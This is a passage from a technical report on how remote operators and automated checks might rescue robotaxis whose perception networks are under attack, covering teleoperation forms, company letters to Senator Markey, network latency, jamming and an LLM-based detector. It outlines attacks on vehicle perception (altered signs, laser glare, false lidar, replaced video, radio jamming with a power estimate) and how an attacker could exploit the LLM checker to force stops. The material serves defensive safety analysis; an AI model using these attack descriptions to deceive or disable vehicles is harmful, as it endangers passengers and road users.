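None of this helps a driverless taxi, whose passengers may be in the back, unable to drive, or asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. Even an alert passenger may have no controls to use. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, only an emergency joystick on its touchscreen, and first responders have to call Tesla and show a badge to use it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla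 Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Anyone who takes over such a car in time will have to do so remotely.

### Forms of remote control

A remote person can do anything from approving a plan to steering the car. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) describes six forms of remote control. The table lists five of them in order of how much the person does. The last column is inferred from how each form works, because Brecht and colleagues did not test any of them with a damaged perception network.

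| Form | What the person does | What the car must still perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative planning | Approves or chooses a path that the car suggests | Lanes, obstacles and other road users, because it has to work out the paths itself |
| Waypoint guidance | Marks points for the car to drive through | Enough to check the route and avoid obstacles along it |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws the exact path | Its own position and movement, plus obstacles if anything could enter the path |
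| Shared control | Steers, brakes and accelerates, while the car corrects dangerous commands | Obstacles |
| Direct control | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Nothing while the link works, as long as the cameras do |

Motional, a robotaxi company, has remote agents review plans that its cars propose. For instance, a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops safely and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve it or suggest a different path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. This is quick and leaves little room for human error, but a car that has isolated its perception network can't propose a sensible plan.

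With waypoint guidance, the operator decides where to go and the car works out how to get there. The car tends to stop and start because it often has to wait for more waypoints. With trajectory guidance, the operator draws a line and the car only has to follow it, which makes this method less sensitive to network delay than remote steering. However, unless the car can detect obstacles, it could hit a pedestrian who steps off the kerb after the operator has drawn the line.

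Shared control and direct control look the same to the operator, who typically has a steering wheel and pedals. But under shared control, the car checks each command and changes any that would cause a collision. Direct control works without onboard perception, but the car still needs some to stop safely if the connection fails.

The kinds of remote help that require the least from the remote person and the network depend most on the car's perception, so an attack on perception rules out the easiest kinds first. This complicates the proposal to defer to a central authority.

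In the sixth form, perception modification, the operator compares the raw sensor data with the car's model of its surroundings and corrects errors in the model. The car then continues by itself. The first version dealt with objects that weren't there, or that the car could safely ignore but couldn't identify. Brecht and colleagues suggest extending it to other parts of the model, such as an object's properties, the map or the area where the car can drive.

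This method seems well suited to an altered sign, since the operator could change "speed limit 45" back to "stop sign". But the classifier would keep producing the wrong label in every frame, so the correction would have to last until the car had passed the sign. Brecht and colleagues do not specify how long a correction should stay valid. The method also helps only if the rest of the perception network is trustworthy. If the attack has affected dozens of objects, correcting them one at a time would take too long.

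### How the experts ranked them

Brecht and colleagues invited eight people from teleoperation research and industry to compare the six forms. The experts watched simulated videos of a car stuck in five situations:

- a false obstacle, caused by bad weather, in a one-way street;
- an unmapped construction site where the car couldn't detect the lanes;
- a badly parked vehicle at a junction, to which the car kept giving way;
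- a parked vehicle that the car could pass only by crossing a solid line;
- a left turn through a gap in busy oncoming traffic.

They rated each form on a five-point scale for five criteria. Completion time runs from when the request appears on the operator's screen until the operator hands control back. Risk from human error is the danger if the operator makes a mistake. Network robustness covers delays, lost data, changes in bandwidth and dropped connections. Controllability is how well the operator can judge how critical a situation is, then choose and carry out a response. Mental demand is how much thought and attention the task takes. The table gives the average rankings, with 1 as the best.

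| Form | Completion time | Risk from human error | Network robustness | Controllability | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Collaborative planning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Waypoint guidance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Shared control | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Direct control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The experts ranked shared control first overall because it works in the widest range of situations, although perception modification looks best in this table. Perception modification and collaborative planning tied for second, and trajectory guidance came last. Brecht and colleagues recommend building the top three forms.

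The first two situations are the most relevant to an attack on perception, and they gave nearly opposite results. For the false obstacle, perception modification ranked first and shared control last. An operator can delete an object that isn't there, whereas under shared control the car might not drive through it. For the construction site, shared control ranked first and perception modification last, and one expert thought perception modification couldn't solve the problem. The best form of help may therefore depend on whether an attacker has added something to the scene or hidden something in it, and the operator may not know which at first.

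These rankings are expert opinions about systems that nobody had built for the workshop. Brecht and colleagues also assumed that all of the car's modules were working, which is not true during an attack, and that perception and planning were separate modules, which is not true of an end-to-end driving system. If the car's obstacle detection is unreliable, shared control loses its main safety feature and becomes little better than direct control, which came last on four of the five criteria. An independent obstacle detector could preserve that safety feature.

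In earlier studies that Brecht and colleagues reviewed, shared control led to fewer collisions than direct control. In a simulation, trajectory guidance handled delay and slippery roads better but was slower. Another study found that perception modification was less mentally demanding than direct control. We can't tell from these comparisons how operators would perform during an attack.

### What companies allow

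In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Most of the replies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only give information or advice. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say that their staff don't drive the vehicles.

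Tesla is the exception. In its reply, the company describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position, so that nobody has to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a kilometre takes almost four minutes, so an operator could clear a junction but would struggle to finish a trip on an ordinary road without becoming a hazard to other traffic.

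Tesla also checks the connection quality and the health of the car's systems before the car accepts commands. It doesn't say whether a suspected attack on the perception network would count as a health problem. If so, the car might reject remote commands when it needed them.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but its letter describes a tool that comes close. If a car is stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it leaves the lane. Moving 15 metres this way would take about 17 seconds. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that the company suspended driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, so Waymo may have little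 use for the tool at the moment.

Remote operators can crash cars even at low speeds. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counts five crashes under remote control in Tesla's reports to the US road safety regulator. In July 2025, an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator there hit a construction barrier at 9 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. A safety monitor was behind the wheel both times. The other three cars hit a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas at 0.4 mph, and a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph.

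Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data consists of crash reports, so a takeover that went well wouldn't appear in it. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate. The reports do show that a remote driver can hit stationary objects that no one was trying to hide.

Remote driving over longer distances is also under way. TechRadar's *Kia's remotely-operated car-sharing trial takes the pain out of parking* describes a South Korean trial in which operators drive empty electric vans to customers and back to a depot, using three mobile networks in case one fails. The operator drives for the whole trip, which is very different from suddenly taking over a car that has lost its perception network.

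### Understanding the scene from a screen

To drive safely, a person needs to know what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this situation awareness. A driver in the car builds it during the drive by looking, listening and feeling how the car moves. A remote operator has to build it from video, other sensor data and perhaps a map.

The operator may also not know what happened before the request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't continuously watch particular cars, but respond when a car sends a question. If a car requests help because of an altered sign, the agent has to work out where the car is, what it was doing and which object is causing the problem. Some tools give the operator more context. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the driving system does, and see what it plans to do.

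Waymo says in its letter that agents answer an average request within seconds, including the network delay. The agents give advice while the car remains in control, and Waymo adds that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The response time doesn't measure how long a person would need before they could safely steer.

Studies of drivers in cars are a rough guide to how much warning a remote operator needs. If people already in the car understand their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning, a remote operator who has never seen the street may need at least as long, although remote operators are trained, awake and expecting requests. Either way, they are unlikely to rescue a car still moving at 50 km/h, so the car has to stop, or at least slow right down, before they take over, and Tesla's rules reflect this.

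There is even less information about errors. Brecht and colleagues say that direct control suffers from reduced situation awareness and high mental workload, but they give no measurements of either. Waymo measures how often its agents are correct and how long they take, but published neither number in its letter. Two of the Tesla crashes involved narrow gaps, one between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and the other between a utility pole and a dumpster. Gaps like these may be hard to judge on a screen, though the quoted reports don't give a cause.

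### Whether the operator can see the attack

A remote operator can help against an attack only if it doesn't fool them too. The table shows what an operator would probably see, inferred from how the attacks work rather than from tests with operators.

| Attack | What the operator sees | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | A stop sign with stickers on it | Reads the sign correctly if the video is sharp enough |
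| Tiny changes to the image before it reaches the network | A normal stop sign | Reads the sign correctly but may not realise there is an attack |
| A laser aimed at the camera | Glare or strange patterns | Notices a problem but may not be able to see the road |
| False lidar signals | An object in the lidar data that is missing from the video | Can spot the mismatch by comparing the two |
| Replacement of the whole video stream | A convincing but false street | Is deceived, unless other information contradicts the video |

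The operator doesn't always have to recognise an attack to give the right answer. In the second row, they only have to read the sign. But an operator who doesn't recognise the attack won't warn the rest of the fleet or suspect that the car's other labels are wrong too.

The first row may also be too optimistic. Waymo's agents respond to requests, so they might never see an altered sign that the classifier had misread with high confidence unless the attack detector notices it first. Even an agent who is already helping the car get around a parked van might overlook a sign further up the road. Labels on the screen could make this worse. A busy operator may accept a box marked "speed limit 45" around a distant, blurry sign. It would be safer to show the operator the unlabelled image first and ask what the sign says.

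A camera's output goes both to the perception network and, usually after compression, to the operator. If an intruder changes the images before these paths separate, the operator and the network receive the same false images. If the intruder changes only the network's copy, the operator still sees the real street. A manufacturer could therefore split off the operator's video as close to the camera as possible and process it on separate hardware. Most of the companies that replied to Markey say they encrypt their communications, but encryption doesn't help if the images were changed before the car encrypted them.

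An operator who suspects false video could compare it with a map, stored photographs of the street or data from another sensor. If the car is stationary, they could also flash its headlights and check whether the light appears on nearby objects. The headlight test might expose a recording, but not an intruder who can edit live images convincingly.

Neither the companies' letters nor Brecht and colleagues' comparison includes a test of whether operators notice manipulated inputs. Such a test should be fairly easy to run. Waymo already trains its agents with playback of real events, and May Mobility builds simulations from sessions that its agents could have handled better. Either company could add altered signs and false video to some of these exercises without telling the agents, then measure how many they notice, how quickly they notice them and how often they report an attack that isn't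 there.

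## Latency, coverage and the time a remote decision takes

Even if an operator recognises an altered sign immediately, the car must first send a picture of it and then wait for an answer. The car keeps moving at full speed during that time unless it has already begun to brake.

### Where the time goes

A remote decision involves seven delays:

1. Detection: the runtime monitor takes time to notice that something is wrong.
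2. Video encoding: the car compresses its camera images so that they fit through a mobile network.
3. Uplink: the data travels from the car to the control centre.
4. Queueing: data can wait in a busy network, and a request can wait for a free operator.
5. Human response: the operator works out what is happening and decides what to do.
6. Downlink: the answer travels back to the car.
7. Actuation: the car turns the answer into braking or steering.

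Latency, the delay in sending data across a link, is only part of the time a remote decision takes. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured all of that time except detection, human response and the wait for an operator. They fixed motion sensors to a remote operator's steering wheel and to the steering wheel in the car, and timed how long the car's wheel took to follow. To time the video, they put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen.

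Video delay and steering delay together averaged about 500 milliseconds over commercial 4G and 5G networks in Luxembourg City. Steering accounted for up to 60% of the total. Most earlier studies measured only the video delay, so they may have missed more than half of the delay that a remote driver experiences.

The network may cause only a small part of the half-second delay. In the same district, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured a round trip of about 28 milliseconds over 5G. If the network performed similarly in both tests, most of the delay came from the camera, the computers, the screen and the steering system, and a faster network wouldn't reduce it much.

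### How far the car travels while it waits

A car needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the brakes act and *a* is the braking rate. At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 m/s. Assume that detection takes 0.33 seconds, or about ten camera frames, and that the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the car decides by itself, it travels 4.6 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all.

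If the car first waits for a person's decision, with 0.15 seconds of latency each way and 5 seconds for the person to respond, *t* rises to 5.63 seconds and the stopping distance to about 94 metres. These figures are optimistic because they leave out video encoding, queueing and actuation. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Onboard stop | Remote stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21 m | 94 m |
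| No latency at all | 21 m | 90 m |
| Latency of 0.5 s each way | 21 m | 104 m |
| Person answers in 1 s | 21 m | 39 m |
| Person answers in 16 s | 21 m | 247 m |
| Braking at 3.41 m/s² | 33 m | 106 m |
| Speed of 100 km/h | 73 m | 221 m |
| Speed of 30 km/h | 9 m | 53 m |
| Speed of 10 km/h | 2 m | 16 m |

A perfect network would shorten the distance the vehicle travels by only 4 metres, while a remote operator who answered in one second would shorten it by more than 55. But a one-second answer is unrealistic, since even drivers in the car understood their surroundings best with at least 16 seconds of warning.

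For the altered stop sign 40 metres away, an onboard stop leaves 19 metres to spare. A remote operator would have about 1.1 seconds to look at the image and decide. The car therefore can't wait for permission to brake, but it can brake and ask at the same time. If it slows at about 2.7 m/s², it stops at the line 5.4 seconds after the sign comes into view. The operator's answer arrives after 5.6 seconds, and if it was a false alarm, the car has lost a few seconds.

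The car itself has to make any decision that could prevent a collision in the next few seconds, such as braking for a pedestrian or a possible stop sign. Once it has stopped somewhere safe, it can wait for a remote party to decide whether it should set off again, take another route or go back to relying on its classifier. A remote person could also supervise the car as it crawls along an empty stretch of road at 10 km/h, because they could stop it within 16 metres.

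### The delays that companies reported

In a 2026 inquiry, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. His office published these one-way delays in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A dash means the document gives no number.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
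| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Interiano explains Aurora's reply that a truck's safety shouldn't depend on whether anyone answers, because the truck can pull off the freeway by itself. That design is reasonable, but the reply doesn't answer the question about delay. Tesla's letter doesn't address it either, although delay matters most for remote driving, which only Tesla allows.

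Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance, because its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office objects that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds higher, a difference of 100 milliseconds. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 km through optical fibre, so an ocean crossing could explain more than half of that difference. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, which hardly matters if the agent then takes several seconds to answer.

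Waymo's numbers are medians, which are of very little use for judging safety. Suppose a link delivers 99% of video frames in 150 milliseconds and the other 1% in two seconds. Its median is 150 milliseconds, the same as for a link that is never late. At 30 frames a second, 18 frames a minute would take two seconds to arrive. If all 18 came together, for example as the car passed behind a tall building, the operator's picture would freeze for about 0.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres in that time.

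A median latency may also leave out messages that never arrive, because they have no arrival time. It combines places with good and bad coverage, whereas an attacker can choose to put a sticker at a junction with a poor signal.

Worst-case delays are more useful than typical ones. May Mobility's worst case is roughly four times its typical delay. But even a worst-case figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the company measured, on which roads, and whether it counted lost connections.

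### The 300-millisecond limit

Markey's office warns that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The warning is based on a simulator experiment with 28 people, reported in *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019). Participants drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in tasks that included parking, a double bend and a pylon course. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse, especially around the pylons, but they could often cope with simpler or slower tasks. A varying delay did not consistently make their driving worse.

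The experiment is good evidence that 300 milliseconds of latency can be too much for difficult manoeuvres. The problem could start anywhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and the threshold would depend on the task, so the experiment doesn't establish a limit. A few months earlier, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) had cited a user study in describing 300 milliseconds as tolerable, and proposed a maximum of 250.

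Other proposed latency limits vary widely. Provost and colleagues cite one recommendation of no more than 170 milliseconds and a study in which driving got worse above 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable above 500. None of these limits applies directly to remote assistance, because an assistant's advice doesn't have to arrive in time to keep the car in its lane. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency would make assistance dangerous.

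Reported delay also depends heavily on what researchers count. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues asked 25 people to drive a simulated car past hazards such as a rolling box, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay to a system that already had about 413, so the total was about 500 or 700 milliseconds. Reporting only the added delay would understate the total by more than half.

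At these totals, the extra delay increased the strain on the drivers but affected their driving only modestly. With 300 milliseconds added and reasonably clear video, their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions. The researchers could not show this with heavily compressed video. The speed result is encouraging for usability but weak evidence of safety, because a person who drives just as fast with a longer delay travels further before their response takes effect. With a total delay of 700 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres before it responds to an event, even if the driver reacts instantly.

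Video quality also matters when a remote operator has to read an altered sign. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reacted significantly more slowly to heavily compressed images. When a connection is poor, the system can send clear video late or blurry video on time. It should send the clear video if the car is stopped and the operator has to read a distant sign.

### What happens on real 5G networks

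The measurements in Luxembourg show 5G at its best. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* reports that none of the 85,068 test packets was lost, but Provost and colleagues kept the car stationary in a car park because cables connected its steering-wheel sensors to the measuring equipment.

Conditions were harder in Minneapolis, where Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, tested the city's three major networks at driving speeds of 16 to 65 km/h. Mobile networks give most of their capacity to downloads because people mainly watch videos and load web pages, but a remotely operated car needs most of it for uploads. Download speeds averaged 263 to 570 megabits per second, while upload speeds averaged only 47 to 78.

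One camera needs about 8 megabits per second, so a single video stream usually got through. A lidar with 64 beams needs 277 megabits per second. Four cameras and one such lidar would need 309, about four times the fastest average upload speed, so the car would have to send a much reduced version of the lidar data. This makes it harder for an operator to expose a false object by comparing the video with the lidar data, because the reduced version might leave out the detail that reveals the attack.

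Video frames also took about 48% longer to arrive when the radio signal went from good to poor. Errors on the radio link had a similar effect, because the network resends damaged data and the frame has to wait for it. When the share of damaged blocks fell from more than 10% to below 5%, frame delay dropped by about 36%. A connection can therefore lose data over the air without losing any video, and the operator will notice only that the picture is late.

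The largest increases in delay came from handovers, when the car's connection moves from one mobile cell to another. On a loop with several turns, the connection sometimes switched to a new cell and back within 15 seconds, and frame delay rose by up to 85%. This is a problem for a remote operator because cars turn at junctions, where signs and crossing traffic matter most.

Fezeu and colleagues conclude that driving with a single camera is feasible most of the time, but that occasional long delays are still a safety concern. Late frames can also delay the frames that follow. The radio hardware often detected a problem well before the video software reacted, so a remotely driven car could use the radio's readings as an early warning and slow down before the picture freezes.

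Coverage varies between streets as well as between cities. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) compares 5G with ITS-G5, a short-range radio system that connects cars to roadside equipment, in a test area in Modena, Italy. It reports that infrastructure coverage affects how well video reaches the operator. A car at 50 km/h takes about 14 seconds to cross a 200-metre gap in coverage, which is far too long for an operator to keep driving it remotely. The operator could still approve a route before the car enters the gap, if the car can follow that route safely by itself.

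Average latency figures don't reveal these places either. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite 4G tests in American cities that found an average latency of 82 milliseconds, and another US study that found values of up to 358 milliseconds.

### Congestion and jamming

A connection can also fail because too many people are using it. Fezeu and colleagues point out that several remotely operated cars in one area would compete for the same radio capacity. Congestion is likely at a concert, a large accident or an evacuation, when automated cars are also likely to need help.

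A jammer causes the same kind of loss deliberately, by transmitting noise on the frequencies the car uses. Signal strength in open space falls with the square of the distance, so a weak transmitter close to the car can drown out a strong one far away. If a mast 500 metres away sends the equivalent of 1,000 watts towards the car, a jammer 10 metres away needs only 0.4 watts to produce an equally strong signal at the car. Buildings, antennas and the network's error correction change the exact number, but the closer transmitter still has an advantage. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects a message's content but can't ensure that the message arrives.

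Using several mobile networks helps when one is busy or has a gap in coverage, but it helps less against a jammer that covers all of their frequencies. Fezeu and colleagues looked briefly at combining operators and dropping selected video frames, and found that these measures shorten the longest delays but do not solve the underlying problem.

A car may be unable to tell a jammer from a crowded network or a tunnel, because messages stop arriving in all three cases. It has to assume that no help is coming and fall back on a stop it can make by itself. Choosing how long it should wait first is difficult. If it waits only a fraction of a second, an ordinary handover between cell towers might make it stop, but every extra half-second of waiting adds about 7 metres of travel at 50 km/h.

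### Checking the classifier over 5G

The 5G double-check that Almutairi and Barnawi suggest would avoid the delay of a human response, because a computer would do the checking. Their suggestion appears to draw on the edge-server system that Wu, Xiao and colleagues described in 2020 in *Defense against adversarial attacks in traffic sign images identification based on 5G*.

The server treats an image as a grid of numbers and splits it into a sum of simple patterns, a technique called singular value decomposition:

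*A* = *δ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *δ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *δ*ᵣ*u*ᵣ*v*ᵣᵀ.

Each product of *u* and *v* is a pattern, and its singular value *δ* is the pattern's strength. The strongest patterns contain most of what makes a stop sign look like a stop sign. Wu and colleagues found that attacks mainly change the weaker ones. Their defence works as follows:

1. The car sends the image to the server and also runs its own object detector.
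2. The server keeps the strongest patterns, enough to make up 60–70% of the total strength, and discards the rest.
3. It rebuilds the image in stages, adding ten patterns each time, so that 80 patterns would give eight versions of the image.
4. A classifier labels every version, and the server chooses the label that appears most often and has the highest average confidence.
5. The server sends that label back to the car.

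In tests with printed posters, the unprotected classifier labelled 6–31% of attacked signs correctly, depending on the attack, distance and angle, and the defence raised this to 81–91%. For stickers that looked like graffiti or art, accuracy rose from 11–57% to 86–93%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 1.746%. That loss is small for each image, but it would affect every journey, while attacks are rare. The reported tests don't include an attacker who knows about the filtering and designs a sticker that changes the strongest patterns.

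Wu and colleagues also compared their method over 5G, over 4G and without a network.

| Version | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 5G | 87.58% | 7.12 ms |
| 4G | 87.85% | 33.19 ms |
| Offline | 85.69% | 15.75 ms |

These results undermine the case for using 5G. The offline version's accuracy was less than two percentage points lower, and it took under 9 milliseconds longer, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 centimetres. The 5G time is also hard to reproduce on a public network. Wu and colleagues describe their experiment as a simulation, while Fezeu and colleagues measured an average round trip of 37 milliseconds to a nearby server in Minneapolis. That delay alone is longer than the offline version takes, even without the time needed to process the image.

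The table shows that 4G made the system slower but not less accurate, contrary to Almutairi and Barnawi's claim that accuracy suffers. Their complaint about the missing backup is fairer, because Wu and colleagues propose fallbacks but didn't build or test them. They recommend that a car that loses 5G switch to 4G or 3G, and slow down or park in the nearest safe place until the connection returns. They also want the car to park if the server can't correct an attacked image. The simplest backup would be to run the same filter in the car, which would then need the network only for tasks its own computer can't handle.

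### Asking a language model

A language model could give a different kind of second opinion, because it can consider whether a scene makes sense. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, built a system called Hudson for this purpose. It takes the driving software's list of objects, with their positions and speeds, and turns several frames of it into a written description. The instructions tell the model to look for three kinds of inconsistency:

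- something that doesn't fit the place, such as a 100 km/h sign in a school zone;
- movement that doesn't fit the object, such as a pedestrian at 70 km/h;
- a sudden change between frames, such as a stop sign that turns into a speed limit sign.

The model then chooses an action, such as slowing down or changing lanes. It receives text and no images, so a sticker can't mislead it directly, but the description it receives can still be false.

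Song and colleagues ran 3,300 simulated attacks with GPT-4 and repeated them with two smaller open models. "Safe decision" in the table means the car neither crashed nor stopped unnecessarily. The last column is the distance a car travels at 50 km/h during the average response.

| Model | Attacks detected | Safe decision | Response time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 11.8 s | 164 m |
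| Llama 3 (8B) | 63.6% | 73.9% | 3.23 s | 45 m |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 73.6% | 80.0% | 2.39 s | 33 m |

Most of the improvement came from the instructions. Without them, GPT-4 made a safe decision in only 14.5% of attacks, because it treated every description as accurate. In 100 ordinary scenes, it always chose a safe action, though it wrongly labeled seven inconsistent and was needlessly cautious in ten.

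GPT-4 detected every attack that turned a stop sign into a speed limit sign, and responded safely each time. But this probably overstates how well it would handle stickers. Each test began with four unaltered frames, so the model saw the stop sign before it changed. For attacks that changed an object's label, nearly two-thirds of GPT-4's explanations relied on changes over time, and its decisions got worse when it had fewer clean frames. A sticker is there from the moment the sign comes into view, so a stop sign misread as a 45 mph sign on a fast suburban road would look normal from the start.

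Hudson is also weak against an attacker who wants to stop the car. When a false stop sign appeared, GPT-4 detected something odd in 90% of tests but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13%. It usually selected stopping as the safer option.

All three models are old, and newer ones would probably reason better, but speed is a separate problem. To stop at the sign 40 metres away with hard braking, the car needs an answer within about 1.4 seconds of the alarm. Gemma produced about 79 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or roughly 110 in that time, but its average answer had 189. A shorter answer would be faster, but might leave out the reasoning that helps the model find the inconsistency.

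GPT-4 also runs on its developer's servers, so a car that relied on it would still need a connection. The open models are small enough to run on a desktop computer like the one Song and colleagues used, and perhaps in a car. One of them could take the remote operator's place in the stopping example, with the car braking gently while it waits for an answer. At Gemma's speed, the answer would arrive less than halfway through the 5.1 seconds of braking, early enough for the car to speed up again if the sign was genuine.

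## Final authority over the vehicle, and attacks on the remote channel

An answer that arrives in time can still be wrong or come from an attacker. If it conflicts with the car's own sensors and software, the car needs a rule for which to follow. Almutairi and Barnawi would give the central authority the final decision, while most robotaxi companies leave it to the car.

### What the companies promise

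Six companies described an onboard veto over remote advice in their 2026 letters to Senator Markey.

| Company | What the onboard system does with remote advice |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Acts on it only if and when it can find a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Has to validate and approve it, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Checks the surroundings at the moment of the manoeuvre, and does not proceed if it detects a risk |
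| Nuro | Overrides any input that could create a safety risk |
| Waymo | Can reject it, and refuses unsafe paths |
| Zoox | Decides whether and how to follow it, and ignores guidance that conflicts with reality |

In an example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route and the car waited before taking it because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. The company says it checks in every software release that its cars still refuse unsafe paths.

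In its letter, Tesla lists conditions for accepting remote commands, such as a good connection, but doesn't promise that the car will refuse a dangerous command. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey nevertheless counts Tesla among the companies that gave this assurance.

Motional also writes that its remote assistance is not a substitute for autonomy or "a failsafe". The proposal uses remote control as a failsafe, because it has to keep the car safe after the classifier has failed. Motional's agents couldn't do this, since its cars cannot hand them driving authority.

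### The veto depends on perception

To refuse a path because of a cyclist, the car has to detect the cyclist, predict where they will go and compare that with the path. A car that has isolated its whole perception network can't do any of this in the usual way. Its designers have three options:

- Keep using the suspect network, but only for the veto. An attacker who hides a pedestrian from the network then also disables the veto, and one who creates a false obstacle can make the car refuse correct instructions.
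- Drop the veto. The car then carries out a remote operator's mistakes and an attacker's forged commands.
- Use an independent check, such as the lidar obstacle detector in Perception Simplex. This preserves part of the veto.

The table shows how much an independent lidar check would preserve. The entries are inferred from how the two systems work, because nobody seems to have tested both against the same bad instructions.

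| Wrong remote instruction | Car with working perception | Car with only a lidar obstacle check |
|---|---|---|
| Drive into a parked lorry | Refuses | Refuses, if it is going slowly enough |
| Pull out in front of a moving car | Usually refuses | May brake too late, because the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles |
| Ignore a stop sign | Refuses if it reads the sign correctly | Obeys if the road is clear |
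| Pass a stopped school bus | Refuses if it recognises the bus's signals | Obeys if the road is clear |

If the car has isolated only its sign classifier, it can still reject remote commands that would make it hit something. But it can check a remote operator's reading of a sign only if the sign is on its map.

Some remote advice also has to override the car's normal rules. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so the car can't reject their advice just because it is unusual.

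The prototype in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) hands control to a remote driver when, for example, its perception becomes too uncertain. The driver has a steering wheel, pedals, three large screens and a moving seat that reproduces the car's vibrations. This equipment may help the driver understand the scene, but a handoff caused by uncertain perception happens when the car is least able to detect the driver's mistakes.

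A cautious rule is to let the car move only if the remote operator and an onboard check both approve. Suppose each wrongly approves 1% of dangerous moves. If their errors are independent, only 0.01% of dangerous moves get through. The rule also causes more unnecessary stops. If each wrongly rejects 5% of safe moves, together they block almost 10% of them.

As with a backup, the protection is weaker if the same situations confuse both the car and the remote operator. Such overlap is likely, since cars tend to ask for help with scenes that are hard to interpret.

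### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so state law required drivers to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next.

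The Waymo stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances. It asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. A delay seems an unlikely explanation, because the bus's signals were already on when the car stopped, and the agent would have had to be looking at a picture from before the stop. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained the agent's answer.

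On the third question, the car had asked the agent because it was uncertain, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the reply. Waymo promises in its letter that the car will refuse an unsafe path, but the agent had supplied information, not a path. If that information had been correct, driving on would have been reasonable.

An operator who identifies an altered stop sign for a car would have the same power. Replacing the classifier's label with a person's defends well against stickers on signs, but the car then depends on that person being right.

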